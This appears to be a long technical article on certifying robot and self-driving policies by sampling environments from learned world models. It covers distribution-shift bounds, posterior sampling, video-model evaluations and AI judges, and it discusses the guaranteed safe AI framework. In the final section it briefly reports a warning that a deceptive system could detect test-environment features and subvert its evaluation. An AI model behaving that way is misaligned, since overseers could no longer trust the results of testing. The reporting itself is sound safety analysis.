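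A limit on the largest change is much stronger than a limit on the average. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) assumes that no value moves by more than η between calibration and deployment. Adding η to the conformal threshold then restores the guarantee. If the owner knows that no morning's crossing probability will be more than 0.02 below its simulated value, they can lower the requirement by 0.02 and keep the same ε.

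### Building the shift into the sampled program

These rules also work when the designer uses the sample to choose the design. An ambiguity set is a set of distributions over which a guarantee must hold, usually all those within a given radius of a reference distribution. Erdoğan and Iyengar (2006), in *Ambiguous chance constrained problems and robust optimization*, require a design to satisfy its constraint with probability at least 1 − ε under every distribution in such a set.

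One version of the scenario program covers every deployment distribution within a radius r of the reference distribution in the Prohorov metric. Roughly, two distributions are within r of each other if some coupling of them produces pairs more than r apart with probability at most r. The program draws scenarios from the reference distribution and requires the design to satisfy the constraint at every point within r of each scenario. If the probability, under the reference distribution, of lying within r of a violation is at most ε − r, then the risk under every distribution within the radius is at most ε.

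The designer therefore needs the usual number of scenarios for ε − r instead of ε. Erdoğan and Iyengar (2005), in *On two-stage convex chance constrained problems*, give the formula for a convex problem with n variables:

N ≥ (2n/(ε − r)) ln(2/(ε − r)) + (2/(ε − r)) ln(1/β) + 2n.

For ten variables, ε = 0.01 and β = 10^−5, the bound requires about 12,900 scenarios without a shift and about 28,600 with a shift of r = 0.005. With r = 0.01 or more, no number of scenarios is enough.

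Since r is both a distance and a probability, its value depends on the units of distance. With W = 0.0001, Markov's inequality gives r = √W = 0.01, and a margin of 0.01 puts 79% of mornings in the last example too close to failure. If the owner measures slip probabilities in percentage points, W becomes 0.01 and r becomes 0.1, so the margin is 0.1 points and the allowance for the shift is 0.1, as in the first row of the table. The Wasserstein rule avoids this problem because the designer chooses t separately.

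The 2025 theorem of Campi, Carè and colleagues also lets the designer choose the margin after solving the problem. The design may come from an ordinary scenario program, in which case its complexity includes every scenario within t of a violation, as well as the scenarios that hold the design in place. The interval formula from the third section turns this count into a bound on p(t), to which the designer adds W/t. The theorem requires a convex problem, allows violations at a penalty, and assumes that scenarios have zero probability of falling exactly on the boundary of a constraint.

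The designer can reduce the count by adding a few perturbed copies of each scenario to the program. The certificate still covers every point within the margin, not only the copies. In an example with flight data, Campi and colleagues fit a band that should contain future measurements. Adding perturbed copies made the band 18% wider and reduced the upper bound on p(t) by a factor of four.

### The parking lot

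*Adversarially and Distributionally Robust Virtual Energy Storage Systems via the Scenario Approach* (Pantazis, Mignoni and colleagues, 2025) applies this theorem to a car park whose manager pools the batteries of parked electric cars. Nearby households store energy there, and the manager can trade with an electricity retailer. Cars leave at unpredictable times and take stored energy and capacity with them. The manager chooses a trading schedule, and each scenario is one possible course of these losses and limits over 12 time steps.

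The certified risk is again an upper bound based on the complexity, plus μ/R, where μ is the assumed Wasserstein radius and R is the margin. Pantazis and colleagues try 30 margins, divide β = 10^−5 among them, and keep the margin with the lowest certified risk. Their method also allows the manager to add scenarios or raise the penalty until the bound reaches a target, and β has to cover those attempts as well.

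In the experiment, μ = 0.001 and the margins run from 0.003 to 0.25, so the shift adds 0.333 to the risk at the smallest margin and 0.004 at the largest. Pantazis and colleagues used up to 2,000 scenarios and tested the schedules on 40 other distributions, scaled to lie within the radius, with 10,000 draws from each. The average violation rate of the robust schedule stayed below its certified level. A schedule designed without the margin had a violation rate above the level certified for the robust schedule at 2,000 scenarios.

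This confirms the theorem on synthetic data but gives little information about how tight the bound is. The 40 distributions are random perturbations, not the worst ones in the set, and an average over them can hide a bad one. The experiment also can't show whether 0.001 is the right radius for a real car park, because the shifted distributions were constructed to fit that radius.

The same ratio of radii appears in *Data-driven Reachable Set Estimation with Tunable Adversarial and Wasserstein Distributional Guarantees* (2026), which uses sampled trajectories to estimate which states a system can reach.

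### A ball around the data

Another approach centers the ambiguity set on the empirical distribution, which gives each of the N observed scenarios probability 1/N. Hota, Cherukuri and Lygeros (2018), in *Data-Driven Chance Constrained Optimization under Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets*, require the constraint to hold with the chosen probability under every distribution close to the empirical one.

The radius then has to cover the sampling error as well as any shift, which takes far more data in high dimensions. The standard radius shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/m) when the uncertain quantity has m ≥ 2 dimensions. Halving it takes four times as much data in two dimensions and 2^900 times as much, or about 10^271, for the drone's 900 parameters. With the scenario bound, the radius only has to cover the distance between P and Q, because ε already accounts for the sampling error and doesn't depend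 on m.

A radius around P is easy to confuse with a radius around the empirical distribution. Pantazis and colleagues define their ambiguity set around P, but in their theorem they center it on the empirical distribution. The proof requires the distance from P.

Guo (2026), in *Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets*, centers the ambiguity set on a distribution fitted to the data. The optimizer usually works with scenarios drawn from the fitted distribution, which adds another error. Guo tested a fixed radius meant to make the set contain the true distribution 95% of the time. It did in 87.5% of tasks with as many scenarios as observations, and in 94.2% with ten times as many.

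### Where the radius comes from

Every bound above depends on the Wasserstein radius, which can't be determined from the scenarios. Campi, Carè and colleagues assume that the user knows it. Pantazis and colleagues let the manager choose it and suggest calibrating it on past variability and validation data. The confidence parameter β accounts for the chance of an unlucky sample, but not for a radius that is too small.

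No number of scenarios from P alone gives information about Q. Samples from both can show that the distributions are at least a certain distance apart, as with the two wind distributions, but an upper limit is harder to obtain, and for total variation samples alone can't provide one. Suppose P is continuous and Q gives equal probability to a trillion fixed points drawn from P. The total variation distance is 1, but a sample of a thousand from Q would almost certainly look like a sample from P. A limit on ρ or M has to come from other knowledge, such as weather records that show how often storms occur.

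The Wasserstein distance between P and that Q is small in one or two dimensions, because a trillion points leave only tiny gaps. It can therefore be estimated from data when there are few parameters. In higher dimensions, even computing it is difficult. Guo used a common approximation for problems with five or more dimensions and compared it with an exact calculation in 12 small cases. The approximation converged in ten of them, with an average error of 25%.

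According to Guo, the distance between the true distribution and the center of the set is "unavailable in an ordinary single-environment application". A model that predicts the radius has to learn from examples with known answers, such as simulated tasks with known distributions, repeated environments, or tasks where the designer can control the error of a measurable substitute for the distance.

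If the system has already been deployed in several environments, the designer can use conformal prediction to set the radius. Suppose a company has installed its robot in T buildings and measured how far the simulator's distribution was from the real one in each. If the next building is exchangeable with these, the distance for that building exceeds the largest of the T distances with probability at most 1/(T + 1). The company therefore needs at least 19 buildings for 95% confidence and at least 99 for 99%. It must also add the error probability 1/(T + 1) to β.

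Guo encountered this limit with real financial data. There were only 12 past periods for calibration, so the valid 95% radius was infinite.

The next building may also differ from the earlier ones, and a radius calibrated on those may then be too small. In simulated tasks, Guo fitted a model that predicts the distribution from known features of each task, then calibrated the radius so that the resulting set would contain the true distribution 95% of the time. By an approximate measure, the set contained it in 94.7% of new tasks with familiar features. This fell to 91.0% and 76.2% in two ranges of features outside the data used to fit the model, and to 19.4% when the model had the wrong form. Adding a safety margin raised the average over all four groups only from 70% to 81%.

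A radius that adapts over time can recover from a change in distribution. In a simulated sequence of 1,500 steps, the radius set by Guo's adaptive rule was large enough to contain the truth 94.9% of the time, and the rule needed 123 observations to recover from an abrupt shift. A fixed rule contained it 59.3% of the time and never recovered. The adaptive rule requires feedback after each step on whether its last radius was large enough, and an operator can't count on getting that information before something goes wrong.

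### Real measurements and the radius

If the designer can measure some real environments, the coupling argument can use those measurements directly. Suppose the simulator predicts each morning's slip probability from the weather report, and the owner measures the real floor on 30 randomly chosen mornings. If the prediction is within 0.003, a margin fixed in advance, on all 30 mornings, then with 99% confidence it is off by more than 0.003 on at most 14.2% of all mornings. The risk of a policy on the real floor is then at most p(0.003) + 0.142.

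Checking a single policy directly on the 30 real mornings would give 0.142 without any simulator, so the radius gains nothing in that case. Its advantage is that the 0.142 does not depend on the policy, so it holds for all policies at once, including those designed after the owner has studied the 30 mornings. Each new policy needs only fresh simulated scenarios to bound p(0.003).

If nobody can justify a radius, the designer can report the largest shift for which the certificate still holds. In the exponential example, with t = 0.004, the risk stays below 10% as long as W is at most (0.1 − 0.039) × 0.004, or about 0.00024. Someone who knows the floor can judge whether an average change of that size is plausible, which is easier than choosing a radius from scratch.

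When there is only one real environment, any valid bound below 1 would show that the policy passes there. But W is then the average distance between the sampled models and the real one, so the designer has to know roughly where the real environment lies to bound it. For a single floor, that means measuring its slip probability, and the owner could then check the policy directly at the measured value.

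## How can environment models be drawn from learned and generative world models?

In the walkway example, drawing an environment model means drawing one slip probability. Nobody can write down the transition probabilities for a household robot or a self-driving car, so designers train a world model on recorded data. Each trained model is one scenario. To draw more scenarios, the designer has to vary something between models, and that choice determines the distribution P that the certificate covers.

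### A posterior built from counts

A Bayesian designer begins with a prior, a probability distribution over models that represents their beliefs before seeing the data. Bayes' rule combines the prior with the data to give the posterior, and each draw from the posterior is a complete model. *Optimal Posterior Sampling for Policy Identification in Tabular Markov Decision Processes* (2026) notes that a distribution over the transition probabilities is equivalent to a distribution over MDPs.

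A convenient prior is the Dirichlet distribution, which describes random lists of probabilities that add up to 1. It has one weight for each possible next state. *Posterior sampling for reinforcement learning* (2017) starts every weight at 1 and adds 1 to a state's weight each time the system moves there. Suppose the robot takes 500 steps on one floor and slips once. The owner then proceeds as follows:

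1. Give "next cell" and "fallen" a weight of 1 each, which makes all slip probabilities from 0 to 1 equally likely.
2. Add the counts, so the weights become 500 and 2.
3. Draw a slip probability v from the Dirichlet distribution with these weights. About 95% of draws are between 0.0005 and 0.011.
4. Build the MDP with this v in all ten cells and run the model checker. A draw of 0.003 gives a crossing probability of 0.970 and passes, while a draw of 0.012 gives 0.886 and fails.
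5. Repeat this N times and apply the exact binomial bound to the number of failures.

This example is simple enough to solve by formula, and the policy fails in 3.2% of models under the posterior. With 459 draws, about 15 would fail, and the upper bound on the failure rate would be about 5.8% at 99% confidence. Since draws take almost no compute, the owner could take 100,000, which would lower the bound to about 3.3%.

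The result depends heavily on the prior. *Optimal Posterior Sampling* uses an independent Dirichlet prior for each state and action, and describes its posterior mainly as a tool for guiding exploration. If the owner also uses independent priors, with 50 of the 500 steps in each cell, the policy fails in about 98% of the sampled models. Fifty safe steps leave an average slip probability of about 2% in each cell, and the robot has to get through ten cells. The first calculation used the same data, but it also used the fact that all the cells share one floor.

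The posterior above also describes one fixed floor. If the owner pools steps from many mornings, of which 2% are wet, the posterior concentrates around the average slip probability of 0.00296. Every sampled model then passes with a crossing probability of about 0.97, although the policy fails on 2% of mornings. To sample mornings, the owner has to give each morning its own v and learn how v varies between mornings.

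### Hidden states and fitted simulators

Many systems can't be reduced to a table of counts because nobody observes their states directly. Lefringhausen, Daniels and colleagues (2026) address this case in *A Bayesian Framework for Safe Optimal Control of Unknown Systems* and demonstrate their method on a vertical farm. They assume that the designer knows the form of the equations but not the parameters, and has a log of inputs and noisy measurements. The posterior covers both the parameters and the past states, and can't be written in closed form.

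Lefringhausen and colleagues sample model parameters and hidden state histories with particle Markov chain Monte Carlo. In one version, the algorithm proposes new parameters and accepts them with a probability that is higher when they explain the log better. To judge a proposal, it simulates many possible histories of the hidden state and measures how well they match the log. Each retained draw consists of a set of parameters and a state history. They then add random future disturbances to each draw to form one scenario.

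Successive draws from the same chain are correlated, so they amount to fewer independent scenarios than the number drawn. Lefringhausen and colleagues suggest keeping only widely spaced draws or running a separate chain for each one. They also discard the early draws, which depend on the starting point, though they note that no rigorous rule determines how many to discard. If two very different explanations fit the log, a chain can stay near one of them for its whole length, and spacing out the draws wouldn't reveal the other.

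Because each scenario includes the future disturbances, it determines a single run of the system for any controller. The guarantee therefore limits the overall probability of breaking a constraint, averaged over models and disturbances. On the walkway, with the shared slip probability from the 500 steps, the overall probability of falling is 3.9%. The share of models that miss the specification is a different quantity, and its value of 3.2% is close only by coincidence. Only about a tenth of the falls happen in those models.

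Posterior samples can also be used to design controllers. *Learning Dynamics from Infrequent Output Measurements for Uncertainty-Aware Optimal Control* (2025) chooses one input sequence that satisfies the constraints in every sampled model. *Learning-Based Optimal Control with Performance Guarantees for Unknown Systems with Latent States* (2023), an earlier paper from Lefringhausen's group, derived its guarantee from scenario theory for non-convex problems, which uses the same samples for design and certification. Lefringhausen and colleagues call that formulation conservative and computationally demanding, and they now validate the finished controller on separate scenarios.

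Engineers more often fit a simulator by searching for the parameter values that reproduce the logs best. This gives one model, so it gives one scenario. There are several ways to turn the fit into a distribution, and they aren't interchangeable:

- Refitting to randomly resampled logs produces models that differ because the data are limited.
- Fitting a separate model to each day's log produces models that differ because the days differ, and also because each fit has its own error, which the lower bounds in the fifth section can cover.
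- Drawing parameters from a range around the best fit produces models that follow the engineer's choice of range.

### Five networks are five scenarios

When the world model is a neural network, designers often train an ensemble of several copies, using different random starting weights or different resamples of the data. For a fixed data set, networks trained with independent random seeds are independent draws from the distribution of networks that the training procedure can produce. That distribution is generally not a Bayesian posterior. If all the logs come from dry mornings, every network may predict a dry floor.

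If a policy passes in all five networks of an ensemble, the basic formula gives ε = 1 − 0.01^(1/5), so with 99% confidence the policy fails in at most about 60% of networks trained this way. At 90% confidence, the bound is 37%. Certifying a risk of 1% at 99% confidence takes 459 networks. If the designer trains seven networks and keeps the five that predict best, the five-network bounds need a correction because the five are no longer independent draws.

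A thousand simulated runs, or rollouts, in the same network measure the policy's success rate there very accurately, but they give no information about what would happen in a network with different weights. The table assumes that every rollout succeeds and that the specification requires a success probability of at least 0.9.

| Successful rollouts | Certified share of networks that miss the specification, at 99% confidence |
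|---|---|
| 1,000 in one network | 99% |
| 200 in each of five networks | 60% |
| 1 in each of 1,000 networks | 4.6% |
| 200 in each of 1,000 networks | 0.46% |

Putting N = 1,000 into the basic formula for the first row gives 0.46%, which is valid for the next rollout in the same network. The third row uses the same number of rollouts but spreads them over a thousand networks, and one success in each is enough for a modest claim about the share of bad networks.

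Averaging over an ensemble can hide a failure, just as averaging over mornings can. If the designer picks one of the five networks at random for each rollout, the robot may get across often enough overall but still miss the specification in one network.

Training hundreds of large video models would be very expensive, and current evaluations generally use one. For example, in *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model*, Quevedo, Liang and Yang (2025) train one video model that responds to a robot's actions, then estimate each policy's performance from random rollouts inside it.

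### Generating scenarios from a policy's trajectories

The word "scenario" adds to the confusion between models and trajectories. Prashant and Easwaran (2026), in *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees*, apply scenario bounds to a learned policy but sample its trajectories in one fixed simulator. They use the standard test environments Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, and CartPole, in which a moving cart balances a pole.

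Prashant and Easwaran's certificate is a barrier function, which assigns a score to each state. A system that starts in the region where scores are zero or more should stay there. To compute the scores, they train a variational autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each image of the environment into a short list of numbers, z, and can turn such a list back into an image. The score is a weighted sum of the numbers in z, plus a constant.

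Ideally, the program would choose the weights that maximize the lowest score the system can reach in one step from inside the region, subject to a limit ε on the probability of an unsafe trajectory. Prashant and Easwaran replace this limit with N sampled trajectories and discard the k unsafe ones. They bound the risk using the third section's theorem for discarded scenarios, with the number of weights as the number of variables. They also fit a second, more generous barrier.

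States inside the generous region but outside the strict one are uncertain, so the method next generates states by decoding points near them and finds the starting states that led to similar situations. The policy then trains further from those starting states. The method uses the generated states to improve the policy and derives the certificate from trajectories.

The reported results use N = 1,000 and an error probability of 0.001. Each entry gives two risk figures, which Prashant and Easwaran describe as a lower and an upper bound.

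| Environment | After initial training | After training on selected starting states | After the same amount of ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.11, 0.41 | 0.09, 0.18 | 0.20, 0.45 |
| CartPole | 0.21, 0.48 | 0.10, 0.15 | 0.21, 0.43 |

The larger figure falls by more than half in both environments, and the gap between the figures is narrower than for the six other training methods compared. Some of those methods have a smaller first figure, such as one with 0.06 on CartPole.

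The figures themselves are less reliable than the ranking. The paper computes them from a simplified formula:

ε = (k + d − 1 + √(2(k + d − 1) ln(1/δ))) / N,

where d is the number of weights, including the constant, and δ is the error probability. With no discarded trajectories and d = 2, this gives 0.0047, but the theorem from which the paper derives it requires 0.0092. The formula also leaves out the factor that pays for choosing which trajectories to discard. The theorem bounds risk only from above, so it doesn't show that the smaller figure in each pair is a lower bound.

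Even with corrected figures, the certificate would cover only the next trajectory in the same simulator. Prashant and Easwaran assume that sampled trajectories represent those in deployment, and call the assumption trivial. It would fail if the deployed pole were longer than the simulated one. To cover poles of different lengths, the designer would have to sample a length for each scenario and test the finished policy at that length.

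### Environments made from prompts

Generative world models can produce a new environment from a text description, an image or a road layout. Waymo's (2026) world model for testing self-driving cars builds on Genie 3, a general-purpose model from Google DeepMind. Engineers control it with written prompts, road layouts and driving inputs, and it generates camera images and lidar (laser distance) data. Waymo's examples include a tornado, a flooded cul-de-sac and an elephant. Its engineers choose these events because they are rare, but Waymo does not report their probabilities or the number of test scenes.

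Other driving developers use similar systems. Wayve's *GAIA-2* (2025) generates video for several camera views at once, based on inputs such as the car's motion, other road users and the road layout. Autonomous Vehicle International reports Wayve's claim that the successor model, GAIA-3, can generate safety-critical variations of a scene for offline testing and has cut the rejection rate of synthetic tests fivefold. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) describes a model that generates video in real time as a driving policy acts. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) reports generating 45-second videos with seven camera views and feeding generated scenes to Xiaomi's own driving software.

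Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, fine-tuned Veo 2, a Google DeepMind video model, to predict what a two-armed robot's four cameras would show after each movement. In eight-second rollouts, they tested eight versions of a policy on 80 combinations of scene and instruction from five tasks. They then used an image editor to change some scenes, adding a colored cloth, a soft toy or an unfamiliar object to pick up.

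In *RoboWorld*, Jeon, Ye and colleagues (2026) ran eight policies from the starting images of a real-world robot benchmark. This produced 4,186 rollouts of 30 seconds each, about 523 per policy, and took 100 GPU hours. They also edited 175 starting images to look like places such as a spacecraft, a mine tunnel or a disaster site, and kept 746 scenes after checking them by hand.

These collections can serve as scenarios only in a limited sense. Each scene sets the starting conditions and the appearance of the surroundings, while one network determines how everything moves. If the scenes are independent draws, the certificate covers new scenes simulated by that network. It doesn't cover errors the network may make in simulating motion, such as how a cup slides, because all 746 scenes share them.

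The scenes also have to come from a definite distribution. If the 80 combinations were random draws and a policy passed in all of them, they would support a risk bound of 5.6% at 99% confidence, but researchers composed them to cover chosen variations. The 746 edited scenes share 175 originals, so if results depend mainly on the original layout, they provide closer to 175 independent draws than 746. With no failures, the certified risk would then be 2.6% instead of 0.6%. Checking scenes by hand also changes the distribution, because only those the checker accepts remain.

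A designer can sample scenes properly by listing the conditions that matter, such as the weather, the time of day and the number of pedestrians, assigning them probabilities from driving records, and choosing the conditions for each prompt at random with those probabilities. Each generated scene is then an independent draw from a stated distribution, provided that the generative model also uses fresh random numbers for each scene and nobody removes scenes because of how the policy performed. Generating 1,000 videos from ten prompts gives ten draws of the conditions with many variations on each, like the measurements from ten days in the seventh section.

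The same tools can also be used to search for failures. Choromanski and colleagues generated a set of hazardous scenes and used a language model to keep only those with an ambiguous instruction or a similar trap. In one scene, the robot had to grab a red block quickly and touched a person's hand. In another, it closed a laptop with scissors lying on it. Such a search can prove that a policy has a dangerous flaw, but it does not estimate how often the flaw would matter.

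### Judging a run without states

In the walkway example, the model checker can determine whether the robot has fallen because "fallen" is a state. A video model produces only images, so a person or a program has to judge from them whether the run met the specification. Choromanski and colleagues used people. Jeon and colleagues used GPT-4o, a model that can interpret images, and gave it the task description and a scoring guide from 0 to 5.

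Jeon and colleagues designed their guide to separate the policy's errors from the simulator's. If a robot picks up the right object and the object then vanishes from the video, a pass/fail judge counts a failure, whereas the guide gives partial credit for how far the robot had got. The judge may use the robot's wrist camera only to detect simulator errors, because that view contains the most of them. To check these choices, they compared the judge's ranking of eight policies with the ranking of the same policies in real tests. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree exactly, was 0.970 for the full method, 0.922 with pass/fail scores and 0.862 when the judge also used the wrist camera to assess success.

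A judge that ranks policies well may still be unsuitable for a safety certificate. This one receives one frame per second, so it would usually miss a collision that lasts a fifth of a second and leaves no trace. It scores the two halves of a run separately and keeps the higher score, skipping the second half if the robot succeeds in the first. That is reasonable for a task such as putting a cup in a bowl, but for a requirement never to hit anyone, the worst moment should count, and it may come after the task is finished.

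Verification needs a rule for counting rollouts in which the simulator breaks down, with objects vanishing or appearing from nowhere. If 1,000 rollouts include 900 successes, 20 failures and 80 breakdowns, leaving out the breakdowns gives a failure rate of 2.2%, and counting them as failures gives 10%. Counting them as failures is the safe choice, because breakdowns may be most common when the robot touches something, which is also when it can do harm.

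Some simulators avoid part of the problem by keeping explicit states. According to *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), OmniDreams generates only the sensor images, while the simulator around it, AlpaSim, handles traffic and physics. A program can then detect a collision from the vehicles' positions, and the designer can vary the traffic directly instead of describing it in a prompt.

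Where a judge is unavoidable, its error rates enter the calculation. Let s be the share of failing runs that the judge flags as failures, f the share of good runs that it flags by mistake, and r the true failure rate. The judge then flags a share

q = f + (s − f) r

of all runs. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, use this equation to certify language models with an AI judge, and it applies equally to rollouts. If s = 0.9 and f = 0.05, a specification that allows a 10% failure rate allows the judge to flag 13.5% of runs.

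The designer has to estimate s and f from runs that people have also labeled. Feng and colleagues lower the threshold for q to allow for errors in these estimates. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) also combines a small set of reliable labels with a large set from the judge.

This works much better for common failures than for rare ones. The same judge flags 5% of a flawless policy's runs and 5.85% of the runs of a policy that fails 1% of the time, so the designer has to know f very precisely to tell the two apart. Under Feng and colleagues' rule, even with unlimited judged runs, it takes about 3,500 human-labeled good runs before a flawless policy has an even chance of being certified at 1% with 99% confidence. People could certify the same policy directly by watching 459 runs and finding no failures.

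The designer can avoid estimating f by counting every flag as a failure, since r is at most q/s when q is at most s. However, the certified failure rate then can't fall below f/s, which is 5.6% for this judge. The designer must still estimate s, which requires examples of failure. A good policy provides few of them, so they usually have to come from worse policies, whose failures may be easier to spot.

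In a certificate over many sampled models, the designer applies this correction to the success rate in each model, then counts the models that pass. But the same judge scores the runs in every model, so if the estimate of s is too high, the corrected success rates can all be too high at once. The calculation in the fifth section assumes instead that errors in different models are independent. The designer should therefore reserve part of β for the chance that the judge's calibration is wrong, and use only the rest for the sampled models and their rollouts.

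## Does a certificate over sampled world models say anything about the real environment?

A designer can generate a thousand kitchens with a video model, test a robot's policy in all of them, and obtain a certificate with a small ε. The robot's safety in a real kitchen depends on how real kitchens differ from the generated ones. This matters beyond robotics because some researchers want to require quantitative guarantees relative to a world model for powerful AI systems.

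### The guaranteed safe AI framework

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) describes systems with three components. The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system affects the outside world. The safety specification states which effects are acceptable. The verifier gives a quantitative guarantee, such as a proof or a bound on a probability, that the system meets the specification relative to the world model.

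Their definition allows a single world model, a set of them or a distribution over them. It also requires the world model to cover every future effect relevant to the specification, and to err on the side of caution where feasible. One of their examples is a household robot, whose world model would describe the variety of homes and tasks. A designer with a distribution over homes could sample 459 homes and apply the basic bound.

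A scenario certificate fits the formal version of the definition, in which a specification gives each pair of policy and world model a value between 0 and 1, and the verifier computes or estimates that value, possibly by a random procedure. The designer can turn a distribution over environments into one world model by making the sampled parameters part of its state, drawn once at the start and then fixed. If the value is the share of environments in which the policy passes, the scenario bound places it between 1 − ε and 1, and is wrong with probability at most β.

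Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from level 0, which gives no guarantee, to level 10. They consider only the top three levels strong enough:

- Level 8 gives a formula for how much of the state space remains uncovered after a finite amount of testing.
- Level 9 gives a sound upper bound on the probability of failure.
- Level 10 adds a proof short enough for people to read and check.

The ranking doesn't include scenario bounds. Drawing random test cases from a template is only level 3, but the theorem adds a guarantee for a finite sample, which brings the method close to level 8. The match isn't exact, because a scenario bound limits the probability of failure and can hold even when the samples cover almost none of the state space. The method falls short of level 9 because the bound can be false with probability β, but this hardly matters if β is 10^−10.

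A separate ranking of world models puts trained black-box simulators, such as video models, at level 1 of 5. Level 3 requires causal models that human experts have fully audited, and level 4 requires models formally verified against the laws of physics. A certificate over generated kitchens therefore combines a fairly strong verifier with a weak world model.

### What the certificate proves

The certificate is a theorem about the environments that this generator produces. Its proof doesn't depend on whether they resemble the real environment, so it would still hold if every generated environment had the wrong physics.

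The *Singapore Consensus* (2025), a statement of AI safety research priorities, separates verification ("did I build the system right?") from validation ("did I build the right system?"). The scenario bound is a verification tool, but checking that the generated kitchens resemble real ones is a form of validation and requires data from real kitchens.

Dalrymple and colleagues object to safety claims based only on testing because such claims assume that test conditions resemble deployment. For example, a self-driving car's record of a million safe miles may stop applying once human drivers become more aggressive around such cars. The objection applies equally to a certificate from sampled world models.

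The certificate holds for the real environment only if that environment is a draw from the generator's distribution, or if the deployment distribution lies within a known distance of the generator's, so that the transfer rules in the eighth section apply. The policy must also behave the same way in the real environment as in the sampled models. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a deceptive system could detect features unique to the test environment and subvert the evaluation.

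A certificate over sampled world models can extend to real kitchens, even though real kitchens are not drawn from a neural network. Suppose the designer can pair each real kitchen with a simulated counterpart, for example by starting the video model from a photograph, and that these counterparts follow the distribution the designer sampled from. Let δ be the share of pairs in which the policy passes in the simulated kitchen but fails in the real one. Then the violation probability in real kitchens is at most ε + δ. Studies that compare simulators with real tests usually report something less informative than δ.

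### Agreement on which policy is better

Most studies run several policies in a learned simulator and on a real robot, then report the Pearson correlation between the two sets of scores, which is 1 when the paired scores lie exactly on a rising straight line. Jeon and colleagues obtained 0.989 for eight policies against a real-world leaderboard. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports 0.983 for six policies with 90 real sessions each. In that test, however, the world model received each policy's action sequence. The policy never had to react to generated images, so the simulator's errors could not change its actions.

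Other results are lower. *PlayWorld* (2026) reports 0.877, with 20 real runs per policy. A success rate measured from 20 runs can easily be off by ten percentage points, so sampling error in the real tests accounts for some of the disagreement. In *Physical Canvas* (2026), the average correlation over four tasks was 0.602 for one version of the world model and 0.885 for a version also trained on physical-state data.

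A high correlation between simulated and real success rates supports choosing the best of several policies, but not certifying that its real success rate meets a requirement. Suppose a simulator adds ten percentage points to every policy's success rate. Policies that really succeed 50%, 60%, 70% and 80% of the time then score 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%. The correlation is 1, but the best policy appears to meet a 90% requirement when its true success rate is 80%.

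Such biases occur in both directions. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, which includes more than 1,600 real trials, found that the simulator ranked eight policies accurately but predicted success rates lower than the real ones. In *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026), policies tended to do slightly better in the simulator than in reality on three of four tasks. *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) found that two world models made tasks easier than they really were, though it used only five real runs per task and policy. If a simulator underrates a policy, the designer may reject a good one, while overrating it can produce a false certificate.

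### Absolute errors and missed failures

The clearest figures on absolute error compare a learned world model with a conventional simulator instead of a real robot, so they don't include any difference between that simulator and reality. *PrimeSim* (2026) tested eight policies from 300 starting states each. Its predicted success rates were off by 2.8 percentage points on average and 7.0 at most. Two separate sets of 300 runs of the same policy would differ by about three points through chance alone. A competing model was off by 8.3 points on average and underestimated the best policy's success rate by 18.3.

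In *DreamTrue* (2026), the average error over 24 combinations of task, policy and difficulty was 7.08 points, compared with 12.92 for the baseline. The baseline generated successes after failed grasps, and the line fitted to its results would give a success rate of 8.7% for a policy that never succeeds.

Eight policies can't establish that no policy's error will exceed the 7.0 points in *PrimeSim*. With such a limit, a designer could require 0.97 in the world model to be sure of 0.9 in the simulator it imitates. Even if a ninth policy is exchangeable with the eight, its error could exceed all of theirs with probability up to 1/9. A policy trained inside the world model isn't exchangeable with them, so that bound doesn't apply to it. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* cautions that a simulator tuned on familiar policies may misjudge one that reaches new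 states or exploits an error in the model.

A world model can also match a policy's success rate while misrepresenting its failures. In *WorldFailBench*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) compared seven world models with a reference simulator and recorded how often each policy failed through bad planning or bad execution. The world models' frequencies were off by 15.9 to 33.5 points on average. The researchers then chose pairs of nearby scenes where a policy succeeded less often in one than in the other, for instance because a basket had moved. The world models understated the drop in 95.2% of cases.

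This second result is directly relevant to the violation probability, which is the share of environments on the wrong side of such a boundary. If the world model smooths the boundary away, the policy may pass in sampled environments but fail in their real counterparts, and δ is large.

One cause is that world models learn mainly from successful demonstrations. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models Dream of Success*, altered successful sequences of robot actions and ran them to see which ones failed. A model trained on the standard data predicted success for 80% of the 484 failures confirmed in simulation. Adding verified failures to the training data reduced this to 30%, or 38% on average over four separately trained models. On a physical arm, the number of failures predicted as successes fell from 27 of 30 to 10 of 30.

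But the repair also made the model wrongly predict failure for 38% of successful runs, up from 31%. On another set of tasks, the repaired model rated only 2.5% of failures as successes but rated 99.4% of successes as failures. A model that predicted failure for every run would avoid false certificates only because it would never certify any policy, including good ones.

Realistic images are poor evidence that a world model is reliable. *GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study led by a company that builds world models, compared seven of them using 324,000 simulated segments, or about 11,000 to 16,000 full episodes at 20 to 30 segments each. A world model's usefulness for evaluating policies depended mainly on whether it followed the robot's actions faithfully over long runs, and less on how realistic each image looked.

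Learned simulators are more trustworthy for finding failures than for showing that there are none, because a designer can check each failure in the real environment. In the Veo study, recreating the unsafe scenes described in the previous section with real props produced the same behavior. If a simulator shows no failures, the designer has no particular scene to recreate.

### Correcting many simulated runs with a few real ones

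Instead of assuming that a simulator is accurate, a designer can measure its error and subtract it. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, do this with prediction-powered inference, a statistical method for combining a few reliable measurements with many cheap predictions. The steps are:

1. Draw many environments at random, and simulate the policy in all of them.
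2. Choose some of these environments at random and test the policy there on the real robot as well.
3. Average the simulated scores, then add the average of the real score minus the simulated score over the paired environments.

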